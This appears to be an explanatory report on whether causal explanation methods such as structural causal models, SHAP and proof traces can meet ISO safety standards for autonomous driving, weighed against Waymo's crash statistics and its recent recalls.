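ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a chain of causes that might lead, for example, from a low sun to a car that doesn't brake. SHAP produces a ranked list of inputs, and even a perfectly accurate ranking doesn't show which input led to which error, or how the error reached the brakes. Priyadershi and colleagues based a scoring scheme on this mismatch, with 19 criteria derived from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems.

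They scored six methods: SHAP rankings, Grad-CAM heat maps, counterfactual explanations, the written rationales of driving models, structural causal models and causal tracing. A structural causal model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a formula for how each variable depends on its causes. Causal tracing follows an effect back to its causes.

A method gets two points for a criterion if the type of output it produces can satisfy that criterion, one point if it can do so partly, and none if it can't. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the output, so a causal diagram gets full marks for showing causal links even if every link is wrong.

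Hazard identification, the first of seven stages in the life of a system, has four criteria:

- The output contains a directed chain from a condition to the hazardous behaviour.
- It gives the size of the effect.
- It controls for confounding. A low sun often coincides with rush-hour traffic, for instance, and either could explain why a network misses pedestrians at that time of day.
- It lists the conditions that can trigger the hazard.

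The structural causal model scores 8 out of 8. Counterfactual explanations score highest among the four non-causal methods, with 3. The gap is therefore (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues classify causal methods as necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%.

| Stage | Criteria | Best causal method compared with best non-causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% ahead |
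| Safety requirements | 2 | Level |
| Data management | 3 | 50% ahead |
| Model development | 1 | Behind written rationales |
| Verification | 2 | Level |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | Level |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% ahead |

The structural causal model satisfied 16 of the 19 criteria and partly satisfied the other three. SHAP satisfied four and failed nine, and Grad-CAM failed 14. The verdicts don't depend on any single score, because changing any one score by a point leaves all three large gaps at 33% or more.

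The scores rest on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. An investigator could ask whether large distance errors tend to occur in haze (association), what would happen to the errors if engineers added haze (intervention), or whether this car would have braked if the air had been clear that morning (counterfactual). Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP under association and conclude that no amount of engineering can extend it to the other two.

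That is debatable, because in the earlier SHAP example the engineer ran the network on every combination of apparent size and haze, which is an intervention on the network's inputs. But even with full marks for measuring effects, SHAP's ranking would still have no arrows, and its hazard-identification score would rise to 5 at most, leaving a gap of at least 37.5%.

### The test on 1,996 driving clips

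Priyadershi and colleagues then tried three of the methods on one NVIDIA driving model and 1,996 recorded clips. The images had been altered with brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor, at several severities. Because they knew which disturbance each clip had, they could check whether a method found it.

The SHAP test covered silent failures, in which the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the written rationale stayed the same. SHAP placed the active disturbance among its top five factors in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one failure, as the car approached a stop sign, the disturbance was added brightness, and SHAP ranked it eighth. These rankings came from a separate model that predicted how far the path would move. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in this distance, so a better predictor might produce better rankings.

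The causal model learned its cause-and-effect links from the data. It consistently linked brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path, but linked fog only under a looser statistical threshold. It never linked motion blur, rain or blocked sensors to changes in the path, although all three did affect it.

A much simpler comparison, between the paths planned from clean and disturbed images, revealed an effect for all seven. This comparison is a controlled experiment, because each disturbance was deliberately added to copies of the same clips. Controlled experiments are the standard way to answer questions about intervention, so the comparison is stronger evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues imply when they call it correlational and suggest using such methods for screening. A manufacturer can run the same kind of experiment on its own recordings.

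The study also tried to identify the root cause from its effects on the driving model. This was right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have been right 30.8%. This is the most discouraging result for accident investigators, who have to start from the effects because they don't know what disturbed the cameras.

### How much the scores prove

Priyadershi and colleagues assigned all the scores themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the work, and promise to downgrade any verdict those raters contest. They tested only three of the six methods, on a single driving model. They could not apply Grad-CAM to that model, so they based its low score on reasoning alone.

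NVIDIA employs the researchers and supplied the driving model and the recordings, but the scores don't obviously favour it. Written rationales, which its driving models produce, met only three of the 19 criteria.

The most important choice in the research was to read "causal" in Pearl's sense. An engineer could instead read the standards as requiring a well-reasoned account of how a hazard arises. A written analysis backed by test results and a SHAP ranking might then be enough, and the gaps would be smaller. The stricter reading is better for safety, because a plausible account of the wrong cause leads to the wrong repair, but it is also harder to meet. Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models at any stage in two surveys of explanation methods for driving, so manufacturers have little published experience to draw on.

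### Scoring proof traces

Priyadershi and colleagues did not score formal logic. The table below applies their scoring rule to proof traces, using the 11 criteria they published for hazard identification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. **The scores are this report's own judgment, and no independent rater has checked them.** They apply to a system in which a logic program chooses the action, using facts from a neural perception system. As in the study, 2 means that a trace can satisfy the criterion, 1 that it can partly satisfy it, and 0 that it fails.

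| Criterion | Decision | Perception | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard identification** | | | |
| Directed chain of causes | 2 | 0 | Each step leads from facts through a rule to the action, but the chain starts at the network's output |
| Size of the effect | 1 | 0 | Rerunning the rules shows how much a gap or speed matters; nothing shows how much haze matters |
| Control for confounding | 2 | 0 | The trace lists only facts that the rules used; it can't separate low sun from heavy traffic as a cause of missed pedestrians |
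| List of triggering conditions | 1 | 0 | A solver can search the rules for dangerous combinations of facts, but low sun is not one of the facts |
| **Runtime monitoring** | | | |
| Signal available while driving | 2 | 1 | A fast enough program can produce a trace with each decision; it gives a signal about perception only if a rule compares sensors |
| Detection of anomalies | 1 | 1 | Rules catch only the violations and implausible facts that engineers foresaw |
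| Continuously updated safety indicator | 1 | 0 | Engineers must add a margin, such as metres of spare gap, and a false distance makes that margin false too |
| **Incident investigation** | | | |
| Location of the fault | 2 | 1 | The trace shows which rule or fact led to the action; a fact known to be false points to perception, but not to a place inside the network |
| Root cause or symptom | 2 | 0 | An investigator can follow a bad decision back to a wrong setting; a wrong distance is only a symptom of the haze |
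| Known or unknown trigger | 1 | 0 | Investigators can compare the facts with the listed hazards, but a missing rule leaves no line in the trace |
| Support for updating the safety case | 2 | 1 | A rule links to a requirement; a false fact counts against the claimed detection rate but suggests no repair |

For decisions, proof traces score 6 out of 8 on hazard identification, 4 out of 6 on runtime monitoring and 7 out of 8 on incident investigation. For perception, they score only 0, 2 and 2, a weakness that an overall average would hide.

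Some of the decision scores are generous because they give credit for rerunning the rules with other values or searching them for dangerous combinations, which produces evidence that the original trace did not contain. A stricter rater could give no points for either, which would reduce the hazard-identification score to 4. If the rules only described a neural network's actions afterwards, the trace would fail on both the chain of causes and the root cause.

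Engineers can fill part of the perception gap with controlled experiments like the one that worked in the clip test. If adding haze to a recording raises the estimated gap from 50 m to 60 m, the proof trace then shows that a 60 m gap allowed the car to keep going. Together, the experiment and the trace link the haze to the car's failure to brake, and an auditor can repeat both. The method works only for conditions that engineers think to test.

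### Do authorities need explanations at all?

All of this assumes that a safety case needs explanations, which some experts doubt. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 specialists in explainable AI (XAI), certification or both. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They agreed that explainability matters when developing safe AI, but split into two groups over certification.

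Some specialists expected explanation methods to have little influence, because authorities can set performance thresholds instead and the methods are not reliable enough for complex systems. Others had often used the methods successfully, for instance to find errors in image recognition. They argued that anything that exposes defects early belongs in certification, as one small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification. Fresz and colleagues summarised each specialist's view of the likely impact as low for three, low to medium for three, medium for eight and medium to high for one.

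One interviewee proposed judging AI by its results and said its use makes sense if it is likely to reduce road deaths and injuries. Another argued that society already accepts human drivers who cannot truly explain their actions. People often act on intuition and construct a justification afterwards, and XAI might likewise only justify a machine's decisions after the fact. On this view, the only real explanation of a neural network is its complete calculation, which is too long for anyone to understand.

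Two others pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard and generally assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation method can produce false evidence even when the manufacturer is honest. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that its heat maps are faithful, or certifiers would have to learn enough about the methods to check them.

The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the split is weak evidence of how common each view is. The interviews took place in early 2024, before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gave engineers a stronger reason to investigate how AI errors arise.

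### The evidence from crash statistics

Waymo has by far the strongest outcome evidence. Its analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent.

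Many human drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be around three-quarters. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with an earlier and smaller dataset, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more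 in Austin, where there were few miles to study.

No explanation method has comparable evidence that it prevents injuries. For an authority judging whether Waymo's service has made city streets safer, these figures are much better evidence than heat maps or proof traces. Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

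But few manufacturers could make the same argument. IIHS notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. A manufacturer applying for its first approval has no record on public roads and must rely on tests, simulation and argument.

### Rare failures and new software

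Even with 271 million miles of driving, Waymo acknowledges that it cannot yet draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths alone, the rarest harm. The EU's indicative limit is one death per ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. If Waymo's cars averaged 30 km/h, their entire record would come to about 14.6 million hours.

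That record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, because the fleet has grown, and that dividing them by release would leave too little data for each. Both of Waymo's points are fair, but neither shows that the next release will be safe, and the school-bus failures of 2025 began with a single software update.

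A software fault can also affect the whole fleet at once, whereas other drivers don't automatically repeat one driver's mistake about a row of cones. Rivers reports that the two recalls of November 2026 covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. A low average crash rate gives little warning of a fault that is present in every car but has no effect until the cars meet an unusual situation.

The construction-zone incidents would not have affected the 82% figure in any case. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. It also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

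Waymo uses a safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough before it releases each version. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether that process worked, but doesn't treat crash statistics as proof of safety. This division is sensible. The crash record should be the main evidence for claims about average harm on roads where the fleet has driven a long way. For a new release, a new type of road or a repair, the manufacturer needs to know which conditions cause failures.

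A company can stop a dangerous service without knowing the root causes of the problem. Ullrich and colleagues note that engineers can respond to a failed assumption by narrowing the system's scope. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026 before its engineers had found the root causes.

Resuming the service was harder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to update their software, after at least 13 entries into freeway work zones. Waymo did not establish in its filing whether the fault was in perception or planning. It began to resume freeway rides in late July, but by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again. Its engineers may have fixed the original fault and then met a different one, but nobody outside the company can tell without an established cause for the first incidents.
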